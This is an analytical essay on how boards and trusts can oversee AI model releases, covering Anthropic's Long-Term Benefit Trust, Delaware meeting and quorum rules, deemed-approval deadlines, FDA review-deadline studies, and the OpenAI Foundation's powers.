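Anthropic's wording may have added to the confusion. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company calls the notice clauses "protective provisions", a term investors normally use for clauses that bar a company from doing certain things without their consent. A reader who knows the usual meaning could easily mistake a right to be told about a decision for a right to stop it.

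### The trustees and Claude Mythos Preview

The Financial Times has reported that the trustees hear about model launches in advance, and that they encouraged Anthropic to limit the rollout of Claude Mythos Preview. If so, they hear about more than the charter's clause on transfers seems to require. Anthropic has several ways to tell them besides giving notice under that clause.

| What the trustees hear about | Basis | Timing |
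|---|---|---|
| Transfers of shares with at least half of the votes | The charter, as of 2024 | Five calendar days ahead |
| Transfers of a sufficiently capable model | The charter, as of October 2026 | In advance, for an unknown number of days |
| Model launches | Practice, according to the Financial Times | In advance |
| Safety matters | Regular briefings under the Responsible Scaling Policy since April 2026 | Regularly, but not tied to a launch |
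| Information they ask for | An agreement between the trustees and the company | On request, with exceptions |

The Mythos case is the best public evidence that being notified can matter even without a vote. The trustees knew about the model before Anthropic had decided who would get to use it first, and the company chose the cautious option that they favoured. If they had first heard about a general launch from the news, they could only have asked Anthropic to withdraw access.

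But it is unclear how much difference the trustees made. Anthropic's test results already gave its managers a strong reason to restrict the model. The trustees "encouraged" a limited rollout, which suggests they supported a plan already under discussion. A launch that managers wanted and the trustees opposed would be a harder test of the trustees' influence, but no such case is public.

Advance notice of launches may also be only a habit. Managers can drop a habit when they are rushing a launch, which is when the trustees would most need to know. Anthropic could remove this doubt by adding releases to the actions that require notice under its charter.

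### Five conditions for useful notice

Whether a notification right is worth having depends mostly on five details, which a company can settle in the rule itself.

| Condition | What the rule should require | What is public about Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Enough working days to read, meet and ask for another test | Five calendar days for large share transfers |
| Contents | The planned users, the test results, the safeguards and any disagreement among staff | A broad right to request information, with exceptions |
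| Recipient | People who can stop the release, or can quickly reach those who can | Trustees, who elect most of the directors |
| Access | Private meetings with staff and outside evaluators | A right to request outside reviews of risk reports |
| Consequence of failing to notify | The release waits until the recipients have had their full notice period | No published penalty |

The notice period should depend on what the recipients might need to do. Two working days may be enough for a small update that the company can roll back. For a new model with dangerous abilities, a director who finds a gap in the tests needs time to get another test run. If reading takes two working days, arranging a meeting takes three and another test takes five, the notice should arrive at least ten working days before the launch. The period should begin when the recipients have the full documents, because otherwise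 managers could send a short message first and the test results on the last day.

Notifying the board takes managers little effort, so a notification rule can cover many more releases than an approval right could. It should include trials with small groups, such as the Bing test in India, and new products built on old models, such as ChatGPT. However, directors who receive hundreds of notices a year will stop reading them carefully. A company could report routine updates in a monthly list and send a separate notice for each new model or new group of users.

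Directors can't identify the risks of a release from a notice that gives only the model's name and the date. They need the safety test results and a list of any tests that staff did not finish. They also need to know who disagreed with the release, because a summary by the people who want to launch may leave that out.

A right to request more information helps only if the company must answer in time. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's trustees can ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in order to protect confidential customer information, or if the effort would be clearly unreasonable and far exceed the benefit. These exceptions are sensible, but the first could matter in a release like Mythos Preview, where the main safety question may be which customers get the model and what they will do with it.

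The notice should go to people who can act on it. Anthropic's trustees have some influence because they can replace directors, but this may be slow. In October 2026, one of the four board seats that the trust fills had been empty since May, according to loops. The board therefore had three directors elected by the trust and three others, and Anthropic's chief executive could normally break a tie. If the trustees had received five days' notice of a launch that the other three directors supported, the three directors they had elected could not have stopped it.

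The trustees may also hesitate to use their power if they know others can take it away, even if no one ever does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic's founders and employees together will be able to overrule the trust.

**Access to staff and evaluators.** Recipients who get all their information from executives cannot find out what the executives left out or got wrong. A ten-minute conversation with a member of the joint safety board could have corrected the false report that OpenAI's directors received about the GPT-4 enhancements. Directors should be able to have these conversations without a manager present, and staff need to know that the company will not punish them for answering honestly.

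Outside evaluators can also say whether they had enough time and access to test the model properly. Directors may learn more from this than from the results, because finding no dangerous abilities is weak evidence if the evaluators had only two days or could use only a restricted version of the model.

**The consequence of failing to notify.** If there is no penalty for failing to notify the board, a manager who is confident in a product has little to lose by telling it afterwards. Dismissing the chief executive is too drastic for most missed notices, and OpenAI's directors could not make a dismissal last even with several complaints. A smaller, automatic penalty is more credible. The company could require engineers to see a dated receipt from the notice's recipients before opening access to a model, and to suspend access if a launch went ahead without one. The recipients would then get their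 full notice period before access resumed.

For downloadable weights, the receipt has to come first, since suspending access would no longer help.

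## What happens when the board is silent or cannot meet?

A Delaware board can act only at a valid meeting or through written consent from every director. A company can decide in advance what happens to a release if the board does not act, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published a deadline after which the board's silence counts as approval or refusal.

### How a Delaware board acts

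Directors who want to veto a launch may be unable to hold a vote in time if only the chair or the chief executive can call a special meeting. Companies usually set out in their bylaws who may call one. Delaware's statute does not require advance notice of board meetings, as the law firm DLA Piper points out, so the bylaws usually set a notice period too. A decision at a special meeting may be invalid if one director did not get the notice required by the bylaws, although a director who attends without objecting normally waives that requirement.

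The meeting also needs a quorum, normally a majority of all the board's seats. Directors who join by telephone or video count towards it as long as they can all hear each other. Neither a group chat nor a series of separate calls between the chair and each director meets this test.

Under section 141(f) of the Delaware Code, a board can approve a release in writing, without a meeting, only if every director consents. If four of five directors approve a release by email while the fifth is on a long flight, the board has not approved it, although three votes would have been enough at a meeting. The four could still approve it on a call if they had given the fifth director proper notice. A director who reads the email and disagrees also blocks written approval.

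If each of five directors has a 90% chance of being reachable on a given day, independently of the others, the chance of reaching all five is about 59%, and the chance of reaching at least three is about 99%. Finding an hour when three of them are free is harder, but a company that relies on written consent from all five will still fail to get a decision far more often than one that can arrange calls at short notice.

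Directors who expect to be away can consent in advance. Section 141(f) lets them sign a consent that takes effect up to 60 days later, either at a set time or when a stated event happens. All the directors still have to sign, and any of them can revoke their consent before it takes effect. Before a holiday, for example, a board could approve a release on condition that the results of the last hacking tests are below a stated level. If the results were worse, the approval would never take effect.

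Section 110 relaxes these rules during emergencies such as an attack on the United States, a nuclear disaster or an epidemic. The company then has to notify only the directors it can feasibly reach, and emergency bylaws can set the quorum at however many attend. If a meeting still lacks a quorum, the officers who are present count as directors, in order of rank, unless the emergency bylaws provide otherwise. In a disaster, the managers who proposed a release could therefore approve it. A company can prevent this by adopting emergency bylaws that bar officers from voting on releases.

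Unlike a public holiday or a director's illness, a severe cyberattack might be an emergency of this kind, and it could give managers good reasons to release a defensive model quickly.

### Vacancies, ties and conflicts of interest

Written consent does not help a board that has lost its quorum. In *Applied Energetics v. Farley*, the Delaware court ruled that the last director on a three-seat board could not avoid the quorum rule by signing a consent alone. Such a board has to fill some seats before it can vote on a release. Section 223 generally lets the remaining directors do this by majority vote, even if they are too few for a quorum. *Chancery Court Employs Context Driven Analysis in Adopting Nuanced Interpretations* (2021) reports that a judge has had to decide when a board without a quorum may not use this power.

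A single vacancy on Anthropic's board changed its balance but still left it with a quorum. In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, giving the directors it had chosen a majority. Jay Kreps, another of those directors, resigned in May. According to loops, that left the seven-seat board with three directors elected by the trust (Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell) and three others (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi).

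Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie among the six unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. Section 141(d) allows this because it lets a charter give one director more votes than another. The extra voting power also applies in committees unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise, so a company could unintentionally give its chief executive a casting vote on a safety committee.

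If the chief executive has the casting vote, his preference wins when the board is tied, whether the board has a right of approval or a right of veto. His second vote can pass a tied motion to approve or veto the launch, and without that vote the motion fails. The head of the team that proposed the release therefore decides whether the board has approved it. The exception for conflicts of interest would probably not help, because wanting the company's own product to launch is not normally a legal conflict.

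Directors who oppose a release might do better to miss the board meeting than to vote against it. Under Delaware's default rule, a seven-seat board needs four directors for a quorum, even if one seat is empty. If Anthropic had used that rule and the trust's three directors had refused to attend, the other three could not have held a valid meeting, so there could have been no tied vote to break. Under an approval right, this would have blocked the release even though the trust's directors lacked the votes to do so. Under a veto right, it would not have stopped the release. Directors who deliberately stay away also risk a claim that they are neglecting their duties.

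The casting vote and the vacancy both date from before Anthropic's public share sale, which closed on November 20, 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). The company planned new classes of shares for the sale, so a new charter has almost certainly replaced the one loops described. It is not confirmed that the casting vote survived or that the seat is still empty.

The risk from a vacancy probably remains. Anthropic promises in its registration statement for the sale that the trust's directors will be a majority of the board's "authorized" members. That count includes empty seats, so one resignation could again leave the trust's directors without a majority of the people voting.

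Conflicts of interest can also leave a board short of votes. Section 144 covers deals between a company and one of its directors, or another business that the director helps run. The deal gets legal protection if a majority of the disinterested directors approve it with full knowledge of the facts, even if the disinterested directors are fewer than a quorum. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors can approve it instead.

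Unlike an ordinary launch, an agreement to give Quora early access to an OpenAI model could be a conflict-of-interest transaction, because Adam D'Angelo runs Quora and sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. If he stepped aside, a committee of five would have four voting members, who might split evenly. Section 141(c) of Delaware's corporation law lets the board name alternate members in advance to replace anyone who is absent or disqualified. The bylaws can also let the remaining members unanimously choose another director for that meeting.

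### Five possible defaults

A company can decide in advance what the board's silence will mean. The main choices are below.

| Default | What happens if the board does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No release without a vote | The model stays back indefinitely | A safe model may wait only because directors are unavailable |
| Deemed approval | The release goes ahead after the deadline | Managers gain from asking at a bad time |
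| Automatic extension | The board gets a further fixed period | The company still needs a default for when the extension ends |
| Referral | A committee or a named director decides | The substitute may know less or be closer to management |
| Lapse of the request | The model stays back until managers ask again | Managers may have to repeat work although nothing has changed |

A clause that refers only to "lapse after ten days" could lead managers and directors to opposite conclusions, because it is unclear what lapses. If the managers' request lapses, the release cannot go ahead, but if the board's right to object lapses, the board is deemed to have approved the release.

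Referral is also less flexible in Delaware than it looks, because an absent director cannot appoint a proxy to vote. Any substitute must be another director, acting through a committee that the board has authorized to decide.

No AI developer appears to publish a rule for what happens when its board is silent or cannot meet. The nearest example is OpenAI's 2023 rule letting executives decide without the Safety Advisory Group, a staff body. Anthropic's rule on approving risk reports sets no deadline after which silence from the board or the trust counts as approval or refusal.

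Anthropic has a written rule for deadlock among its co-founders, although it does not cover releases. The company's registration statement gives the seven co-founders a joint share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that if most of the founders still involved cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A stockholders' votes. The rule is an example of a company foreseeing a deadlock and settling the result in writing.

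### What silence means in other approval systems

Regulators have used deadlines like these for decades, but their silence does not always mean the same thing.

| System | Usual period | What silence means | What the authority can do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| US merger review | 30 days | The companies may complete the merger, but nobody has approved it | Sue to undo the merger |
| New drug trials in the US | 30 days | The trial may begin | Order the trial to stop |
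| EU merger review | 25 working days, or 90 in an in-depth investigation | The merger counts as cleared | Little, because silence has the effect of a clearance |
| Shareholder agreements | Whatever the contract sets | Consent, refusal or neither, depending on the contract | Whatever the contract allows |

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning a large merger must notify two federal agencies and wait, usually for 30 days. If the agencies do nothing in that time, the companies may go ahead. The agencies can still challenge the merger afterwards, so their silence does not settle whether it is lawful. The permission also lapses after a year, and companies that have not completed the deal by then must file again.

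Article 10(6) of the EU Merger Regulation goes further. If the European Commission misses its deadline, the merger is treated as if the Commission had cleared it. A company that copied this rule for AI releases would need to say whether the board could still order a withdrawal later. Otherwise, managers could argue that the board's silence had also ended its right to reverse the release.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats its own silence as approval for drug trials but not for drug sales. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the agency receives its application, unless the FDA orders a hold. To sell the drug, the company must wait for approval, however late it comes. The difference makes sense because a trial exposes a limited number of volunteers under close observation, while sales may expose millions of patients. An AI developer could likewise treat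 its board's silence as approval for a small trial on its own servers, but require a vote before general access or the publication of weights.

The parties to a shareholder agreement can include a clause that treats an investor's silence as consent after, say, ten business days. Without such a clause, silence does not ordinarily count as consent when a contract requires someone's prior approval.

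Deemed approval would be less safe for a board than these comparisons suggest. A regulator's full-time staff have usually looked at the file and found no reason to object before they let a deadline pass, while a part-time board may let one pass without anyone having opened the file.

The merger authorities also have protection against incomplete information. The EU's review period starts only when the companies have supplied a complete notification. The American agencies can ask for more documents during the first 30 days, and the companies must then normally wait another 30 days after substantially complying. A ten-day release clause without such protection would lack what makes the regulators' deadlines workable.

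### Do deadlines change decisions?

The best-known evidence comes from the FDA. Under a law Congress introduced in 1992, drug companies pay fees and the agency works to review deadlines. By 2008, it aimed to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

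Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effects of the FDA's review deadlines in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008. They examined every new molecular entity, meaning a drug with a new active ingredient, that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they compared the timing of approvals before and after the deadlines existed. They also checked whether drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times.

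Approvals bunched together just before the deadlines. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that the FDA approved many drugs "right up against the deadline". He gave Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA deadlines compromise drug safety* (2008) these comparisons between the drugs approved just before a deadline and the others:

| Later problem | How much likelier for drugs approved just before a deadline |
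|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | Two to three times |
| A new "black box" warning, the most serious kind | Two to seven times |
| Changes in manufacture | Twice |
| Voluntary discontinuation by the manufacturer because of weak demand | Two to seven times |

Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA was preparing a rebuttal as the study came out. FDA staff later disputed the data in a letter to the journal that published the study, and Carpenter's team revised its figures but stood by its main conclusion. The first estimates are therefore only a rough guide to the size of the effect. They were already uncertain because the FDA rarely withdraws a drug for safety reasons, so a few cases can change the result.

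The study also can't show by itself that rushing caused the problems. Reviewers can approve an obviously safe drug early, so the drugs still waiting as a deadline approaches are probably harder cases, which might have caused more trouble even with unlimited time. Comparing them with drugs approved just after the deadline is more informative, since those were probably hard cases too. In 2012, a second study by Carpenter and other colleagues, in the American Journal of Political Science, again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems.

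The evidence that FDA decisions bunched around its deadlines is stronger than the evidence that this caused harm. The bunching matters for boards because the deadlines were fairly weak. No law required the agency to meet them, as KFF Health News notes, and a drug stayed off the market if the agency was late. The deadlines still changed when reviewers made decisions. Under deemed approval, a board that misses its deadline loses the decision, so directors could well face more pressure than FDA reviewers did.

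This pressure could lead some directors to approve a model they had not finished examining, and others to vote no to keep the decision open. A board that often voted no for this reason would delay as many releases as a board with an approval right and no deadline, but with more conflict.

Carpenter and his co-authors recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", according to Psychiatric Times. They thought this would keep reviews as efficient without the added risk. For a board committee with little or no staff, hiring two people who can read test results before the directors meet would probably help more than adding a week to the deadline.

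### A ten-day clause over Christmas

The wording of a deadline can determine whether directors see the evidence. Suppose that on Friday, December 18, 2026, managers ask a board to approve a model, which they plan to launch as soon as the rule allows. The results of the hacking tests do not arrive until the evening of Thursday, December 24, and the directors cannot assemble a quorum until Tuesday, January 5. Under all three drafts below, silence counts as approval after ten days. Working days exclude weekends, Christmas Day and New Year's Day.

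| Draft of the clause | Deadline | Working days with the results | Position when the board meets on January 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten calendar days from the request | Monday, December 28 | 1 | The model has been public for a week |
| Ten working days from the request | Tuesday, January 5 | 6 | The directors can vote, but only that day |
| Ten working days, with the clock stopped until the file is complete | Monday, January 11 | 10 | Four working days remain after that day |

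Under the first draft, managers can launch on December 29 without breaking any rule. When the directors meet, they can only consider withdrawing the model, which is pointless if managers have already published the weights. This can happen without bad faith, though a manager who expected a difficult meeting would have an obvious reason to choose December 18.

The second draft lets the directors vote, but they may discover on January 5 that an important test is missing. They would then have to decide that day whether to approve the model without it or refuse the model. The third draft leaves time for a short test and a second meeting.

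If managers judge whether the file is complete, they can start the ten-day period with a weak report. If the directors judge it, one who dislikes the model could keep asking for documents and delay the release indefinitely. A fixed list of required documents avoids most of this. The company secretary could check the file against the list within two working days. After that, the period could be paused only if the board voted for a specific further test.

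Stopping the clock deals with late results but does not help if the board never meets. If the directors were still unavailable on January 11, the release would go ahead on January 12 before any of them had examined it. A company that finds this unacceptable for its most capable models should make the request lapse at the deadline. In the first draft, that change would have kept the model inside the company over Christmas, and managers would have had to ask again in January.

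### Urgent security fixes

A strict rule against releasing anything without a vote can also make people less safe. Suppose attackers find a way around the safeguards of a public model on December 24. Staff repair the model by retraining it, which technically makes it a new version. If the new version has to wait for a board vote on January 5, the attackers can use the flawed one for 12 days.

Staff can often tighten the filters, block the accounts involved or withdraw the model instead. The rule allows these steps because none of them releases anything new. But filters may not stop the attack, and withdrawal can harm customers who depend on the model, so releasing the repaired version is sometimes the best choice.

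The obvious answer is to exempt urgent fixes from the vote, but then managers may describe too many changes as fixes. They may also be wrong about the effects of a change, even if they mean well, as OpenAI's managers were about the GPT-4o update. A workable exemption would therefore be narrow:

- The fix goes only to people who already have access to the flawed version.
- Staff test it against the old version and find no new dangerous abilities.
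- The board receives notice and the test results the same day.
- The permission lapses after ten working days unless the board approves the new version, and the company then has to restrict or withdraw it.

The last condition gives managers a reason to bring the fix to the board soon after the emergency. Without that condition, they could keep a temporary version in use for months and build the next release on it.

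A company could instead keep the vote but make it faster. The board could delegate the vote on urgent fixes to a one-member committee, with a different outside director on call each week. That director could decide within an hour, but would probably hear only from the managers who want the fix, so a second director should review the decision the next day.

A rule is harder to design when the new model is itself the defence, as Claude Mythos Preview was for Anthropic's selected partners. If attackers had already had a similar model, each day of waiting would have left those partners more exposed, but the release would also have given more people a powerful hacking tool. The narrow exemption would not cover such a release, because the partners would be new users of a model with new abilities. A duty director could decide quickly, but this is the kind of decision a company would most want the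 whole board to make.

A company has less reason to rush out a fix when a model's weights are downloadable. It can publish a repaired version, but it cannot make anyone replace the copy they already have, and attackers will keep the flawed one. If the repair introduced a different problem, the company could not recall the new weights either. For these releases, it can usually keep the rule that nothing goes out without a board vote, even a fix.

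## Can the power to appoint directors control releases?

The power to appoint directors can, over several years, shape how a company handles releases, but it is a slow way to stop a particular release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors but cannot give them orders. If the directors refuse to stop a launch, the trustees have to replace some of them, and the model may be public before the new directors meet. The OpenAI Foundation can replace every director of the company that releases OpenAI's models, and one of the Foundation's committees can halt a release directly.

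### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to serve a stated purpose instead of holding property for particular people, as most trusts do. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company combines making a profit with developing AI responsibly and respecting the interests of the people it affects. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue trustees for ignoring its purpose. The trust agreement therefore lets Anthropic enforce the trust, along with groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough.

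A single share of Class T stock gives the trust the power to elect and remove most of the directors. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share has no economic rights and no expiration date.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Under the trust's rules, serving trustees elect new ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) noted when Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, joined them in July. Their one-year terms let them drop a colleague who does the job badly, but a trustee who often opposes the company could also lose the seat within a year.

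Only one of the first five trustees, the chair Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still serving in October 2026. Paul Christiano, another of the five, now serves on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

Outsiders know little about the trust's internal rules. In early October, loops wrote that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or a voting agreement that the trust appears to be party to. The trust agreement presumably explains how stockholders can dissolve the trust, and the voting agreement may limit whom the trustees can elect. loops thought Anthropic might publish both during its share sale.

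### From one director to a majority

Anthropic increased the trust's power in stages. It said in 2023 that it chose this approach because it wanted time to correct an experimental structure and thought young companies often work best when they have few people to consult.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Investment documents provide for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which is to elect its first director in 2023 |
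| 2023 | Anthropic creates the Class T stock, and the trust can elect one of five directors |
| May 2024 | Anthropic announces the trust's first director, Jay Kreps |
| July 2024 | The trust can elect two of five directors |
| November 2024 | The trust can elect three of five directors |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins, and the trust's directors become a majority of a seven-seat board |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns, and the trust's directors lose their majority |

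The trust was slow to use this power. AI Lab Watch noted that the trust had planned to elect its first director in September 2023, about eight months before Anthropic announced Kreps. After gaining the right to elect a majority of the board, the trust took about 17 months to do so, and that majority lasted only a few weeks. A slow search may produce better directors, but these delays suggest that the trustees could not easily change the board during a dispute over a launch.

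### What the founders and employees control

The November 2026 share sale added two classes of stock. The US Securities and Exchange Commission declared the registration effective on November 18, according to Anthropic (2026). The sale closed two days later, after investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) said the company would create the founders' and employees' special shares immediately before the sale closed, so the new classes should now exist. The first version of the filing, from October 26, had the employees' class starting when the sale closed, but it divided power the same way.

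| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing most of the directors | No |
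| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The seven co-founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the founders together own roughly 10%. Although this is a minority stake, the Class F share gives them control of general stockholder votes, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

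The trust's Class T directors must be a majority of the board's authorized members, so the founders could not outvote them by adding seats. The trust cannot use its share to decide general stockholder votes. Neither the founders nor the trust directly controls release decisions.

The Class F share disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* By default, Delaware law lets stockholders remove directors with staggered terms only for cause, such as serious misconduct. Unless Anthropic's charter overrides that default for Class T, the trustees would find it harder to replace a director over a disagreement about a release.

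### Can anyone overrule the trust?

Anthropic designed the trust so that stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make a major change:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree.
- The trustees and the directors agree, but only before the trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders votes for the change, even if the trustees object.

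Anthropic calls stockholders' power to amend the clauses that protect the trust a "failsafe", and the majority required rises over time. The charter that AI Lab Watch examined in 2024 gave exact figures for this majority. Stockholders could reach it by voting either in separate groups or together.

| Way to reach the threshold | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75%, 50% and 75% of the same three groups |
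| All voting stock together, excluding Class T | 75% | 85% |

At least 75% of the board also had to agree. On a board of seven, that means six, so any two of the trust's four directors could have blocked an amendment.

But loops found nothing in the September 2026 charter that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required its consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of stock. AI Lab Watch noticed a similar clause in 2024 but could not reconcile it with the thresholds for amendments.

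The failsafe is most likely in the trust agreement. Section 242 of Delaware's corporation law gives the holders of a class of stock a separate vote on any charter amendment that would harm that class's special rights. The trust holds the only Class T share, so it could ordinarily vote down an amendment that weakened it. Stockholders could get around that vote if the trust agreement let them dissolve the trust or change the trustees' instructions.

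Mowshowitz read the October registration statement and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That reading is better evidence about the current rules than loops' article, which covered an earlier charter and was written without access to the trust agreement. It also helps explain the purpose of Class E, which Popular AI describes as a vote on specified protections. Anthropic would have little reason to create such a vote if the founders could act alone.

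If employees can provide the necessary consent, the founders can override the trust without outside investors. Under the old 85% threshold, applied to the new share structure, the founders would have needed 34.9 percentage points on top of their 50.1%, equal to about 70% of all Class A votes, including any Class A votes of their own. The share sale may have changed the old percentages, but the comparison shows how much the founders' ability to override the trust depends on whose consent they need.

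Employees might not side with the founders. Some joined Anthropic because they worry about AI risks, and they might see the trust as a useful check. But many also own shares whose value could fall if a major launch were stopped. At OpenAI in November 2023, nearly all of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed Sam Altman, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's employees could also leave, and they have a formal vote on some matters.

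### From an objection to a stopped launch

If Anthropic's trustees think a model planned for release is too dangerous, they cannot tell managers to stop the release. Popular AI points out that the registration statement expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees have to persuade the directors, who must hold a valid meeting, agree by majority vote and instruct the managers.

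Directors do not have to do what the trustees want, because under Delaware law they owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, whoever elected them. A director who honestly concludes that a release meets a PBC's balancing duty can vote for it even if every trustee objects. Directors fail to exercise independent judgment if they vote as the trustees ask without considering the evidence.

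The times below are rough estimates. The fast column assumes that people are available and have already seen the test results.

| Step | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees study the evidence and agree to object | 1 day | 5 days |
| Trustees talk to the directors | 1 day | 3 days |
| Directors arrange a valid meeting | 1 day | 5 days |
| Directors discuss the release and vote | Same day | 2 days |
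| Managers stop the launch | Same day | 1 day |
| **Total if the directors agree** | **3 days** | **16 days** |
| Trustees find and elect a replacement director | 2 more days | 5 more months |
| The new director studies the evidence | 2 more days | 14 more days |
| **Total if the trustees replace a director** | **7 days** | **About 6 months** |

The trust could probably elect a replacement in minutes, since it holds the only Class T share. Finding a suitable person who will take the job during a public dispute is much harder. The slow estimate is based on the seat that Kreps left in May, which was still empty in October. To act quickly, the trustees could keep a short list of candidates who have already agreed to serve.

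The vote could be difficult to win. If all seven seats are full and the three directors outside the trust's control support a launch, the trust's four directors must all vote to stop it. Suppose each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing with the trustees. The chance that all four agree is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If one of the other three directors also opposes the launch, the trust needs only three of its four, and the chance rises to about 82%. Directors who hear the same evidence tend to reach the same view, so the chance of unanimity is probably higher than 41%.

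An empty Class T seat makes the task harder, because the trust's three remaining directors need at least one other director's vote. An older charter also allowed some decisions to require the approval of either the investors' director or 61% of the board. On a board of seven, 61% means five votes, one more than the trust has even with all four of its seats filled. According to loops, a confidential agreement listed those decisions, and the clause was no longer in the charter by September 2026.

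Managers may launch a model while the trust is still acting. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asked Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law who decides whether Anthropic releases a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Frazier did not think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board. Without a rule that makes managers wait, the trust's slower options can at best lead to a withdrawal, which would come too late if the weights had already been published.

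Threatening to replace a director works faster than replacing one. A director who wants to stay on the board may take a trustee's call more seriously, and managers may drop a plan they expect the trust's directors to oppose. But the trustees can make this threat credibly only in serious cases, because good candidates would refuse to serve if the trustees threatened a director over every launch.

The trust's directors could avoid most of these delays by acting before a dispute begins. With four votes at one meeting, they could pass a resolution barring managers from releasing a model above a certain capability level without the board's approval. Later trustees could protect the resolution by electing directors who support it. The founders' 50.1% of general votes would not by itself stop the board from passing the resolution, though the charter might set other limits.

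### The OpenAI Foundation's power

The OpenAI Foundation has a broader power of appointment. Under its agreement with California's attorney general, it can appoint and remove every director of the public benefit corporation that develops and releases OpenAI's models. The Foundation's own board makes these decisions, so it does not need to persuade directors elected by someone else.

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
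|---|---|---|
| Directors it can appoint and remove | Four of seven | All of them |
| Overlap with the company's board | No trustee is a director | Most Foundation directors sit on both boards |
| Financial stake in the company | None | 26% |
| Direct power over a release | None, apart from approving certain risk reports | Its safety committee can halt a release |

In principle, the Foundation's directors could replace the company's whole board and have the new directors order a launch stopped, all on the same day. But to do so, most of them would have to vote to remove themselves or close colleagues from the company's board. Those who objected to a launch could usually raise their objections on that board first, and would need to replace its directors only if they failed to persuade it.

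The overlap makes communication easier but weakens the Foundation's independence. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, thought the agreement offered better protection than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that, because many directors serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Christiano attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, so he can hear its discussions without sharing responsibility for its commercial decisions.

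The Foundation needs its appointment power less in an urgent case, because its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release without replacing any directors. As a backup, the Foundation could dismiss the company's directors if they ignored the committee. Anthropic's trust has only its appointment power and cannot halt a release itself.

### Is the trust powerless?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, made the best-known case against the trust in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. A supermajority of stockholders could apparently change or abolish the trust, but Anthropic had not published the threshold. Stein-Perlman worried that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might be able to reach it. Even without a vote, trustees who feared losing their power might avoid anything that stockholders disliked.

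A large part of Stein-Perlman's complaint was about secrecy. Stein-Perlman saw no good reason for Anthropic to withhold the thresholds unless they would make the trust look weak. Stein-Perlman did not argue that the trust should have as much power as possible. Some check on the trustees might be reasonable, but the public could not judge it without seeing the terms.

Morley and colleagues had explained their reasoning in 2023, before this criticism, describing the trust as a modest experiment that had to be both durable and correctable. The failsafe protects stockholders if the trustees misuse their power, and the rising threshold makes the failsafe harder to use as the technology becomes more dangerous. This is a good argument for an override, but it does not address the objection about secrecy.

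Some of Stein-Perlman's worries have since weakened. The thresholds for amendments, disclosed in the 2024 charter, are demanding. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which normally have no votes. Stein-Perlman had also suspected that stockholders' right to "enforce" the trust might let them control it. He later reported on the discussion site LessWrong that an independent person had called this a normal Delaware provision that applies only if the trust breaks its rules. Stein-Perlman had not verified this, but it fits the law of purpose trusts, which someone other than a beneficiary must enforce.

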